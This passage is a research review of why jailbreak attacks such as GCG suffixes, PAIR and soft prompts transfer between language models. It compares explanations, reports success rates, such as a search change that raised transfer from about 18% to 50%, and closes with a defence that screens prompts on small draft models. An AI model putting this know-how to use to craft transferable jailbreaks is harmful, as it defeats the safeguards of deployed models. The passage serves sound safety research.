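*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the overfitting to the search objective. The usual objective requires the source model's reply to meet conditions beyond being harmful. Models naturally word and format their replies differently, so these extra conditions exclude many prompts that would have worked on several models.

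Dropping these demands raised average success on seven other models from 18.4% to 50.3% with Llama-3-8B as the source model, and from 20.5% to 49.9% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' view that the usual search produces attacks that are too narrow. But the improved attacks still used long strings from an automated search, so such strings can work on more than one model.

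The attacks' success rates also rose on their source models, from 31.5% to 85.2% on Llama 3 and from 50.8% to 77.8% on Llama 2. For Llama 3, the transfer ratio averaged over the targets barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.59, so on average the gain on the targets was no more than would be expected from a stronger attack. For Llama 2, the ratio rose from 0.40 to 0.64, as would be expected if the attacks had also become less fitted to their source.

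Transfer still depended heavily on the target's defences. The improved attacks made on Llama 3 succeeded about 88% of the time on Qwen2-7B and Vicuna-7B, but only 21% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 14% on GPT-4 and 11% on Gemma-7B.

### Where the explanations disagree

Overfitting and shared weakness both predict that an attack will do better on a target that resembles its source, but their predictions differ when an attacker keeps improving the attack on the source. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that stronger attacks transfer better. In the *JailBound* tests, however, prompts tuned for success worked more often on the source and less often on every target than prompts tuned for sensitivity. Both findings can be right if an attack can gain strength either by exploiting a weakness that many models have or by exploiting quirks of the source, since only the gains from the common weakness would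 transfer.

Neither explanation accounts for why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other between two models. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. There is a similar asymmetry between Llama 2 and Vicuna. Predicting transfer also requires considering how well the target model resists attacks in general.

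*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) adds the prediction that transfer depends on where the attacker makes the changes. The study tested soft prompts, which are vectors fed directly into a model in place of words. Soft prompts made on one model were overwhelmingly ineffective on others whose vectors had the same length. Overfitting would produce this result, since a search can adjust vectors as finely as it can adjust images. The result doesn't contradict Angell and colleagues, because two models can group prompts in the same way while using different coordinates, and a soft prompt consists only of coordinates.

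The failure of GCG suffixes to transfer from Llama-2-7B-Chat to Llama-2-13B-Chat isn't a clear counterexample to the similarity account, even though the two models are closely related. Angell and colleagues' 20 models didn't include any Llama 2 model, so the similarity of the two sizes is unknown, and Chang and colleagues' results show that related models from separate training runs can differ considerably in their weaknesses. The account also applies only to strong attacks, and the suffixes' success rate on the 7B model is unknown.

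Similarity alone does not as easily explain why the same suffixes work on Vicuna-13B, because Llama-2-7B-Chat would have to be much more similar to Vicuna than to the larger Llama-2 model. All three models are open, so anyone could check this by calculating their neighbour overlap.

None of these studies measures diversion and transfer on the same individual prompts. Lin and colleagues come closest. For each of three attacks, they report the transfer rates and the average change in perceived importance between the source and target models. The change was larger for GCG than for PAIR, so GCG should transfer worse. On AdvBench, it transferred worse than PAIR to four of the six target models, but better to Vicuna and Mistral. Three averages can't show whether the prompts that no longer divert the target model are the ones that fail.

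The missing measurement matters because a diversion could itself exploit a weakness that similar models share, and so transfer between them. To test this, researchers would need to measure the diversion on both models for each prompt, then check whether the diversion predicts success on the target model better than the attack's strength on the source model does.

### Screening prompts with small models

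Transfer can also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (May 2026) proposes testing each prompt on a very small model before it reaches a large one. The small model writes 20 draft replies, and a safety classifier checks them. If more than 15% are unsafe, the system blocks the prompt.

The researchers made attacks on three large models and tried them on six small ones with 125 million to one billion parameters. Transfer was uneven, but the defence doesn't need an attack to work every time. Because harmless prompts almost never produced an unsafe draft, even a few were a warning.

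With the best small model, the system missed an average of 32% fewer attacks than the same classifier run on the prompt alone. Both methods passed 98% of harmless prompts. Screening took about a second, while waiting for a large model's full reply and then checking it could take minutes. However, the harmless prompts were everyday questions, and harmless prompts that sound alarming might cause more false alarms.

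The average combines very different results for different attacks. Missed attacks fell by 57% for GCG and by 8% for AutoDAN, although GCG suffixes should be the most closely fitted to their source model. A likely reason is that OPT-125M, the small model used to get these figures, has no safety training for an attack to defeat. It may write something unsafe simply because the prompt still contains a harmful request, so the defence could catch an attack that would fail on every safety-trained model except its source.
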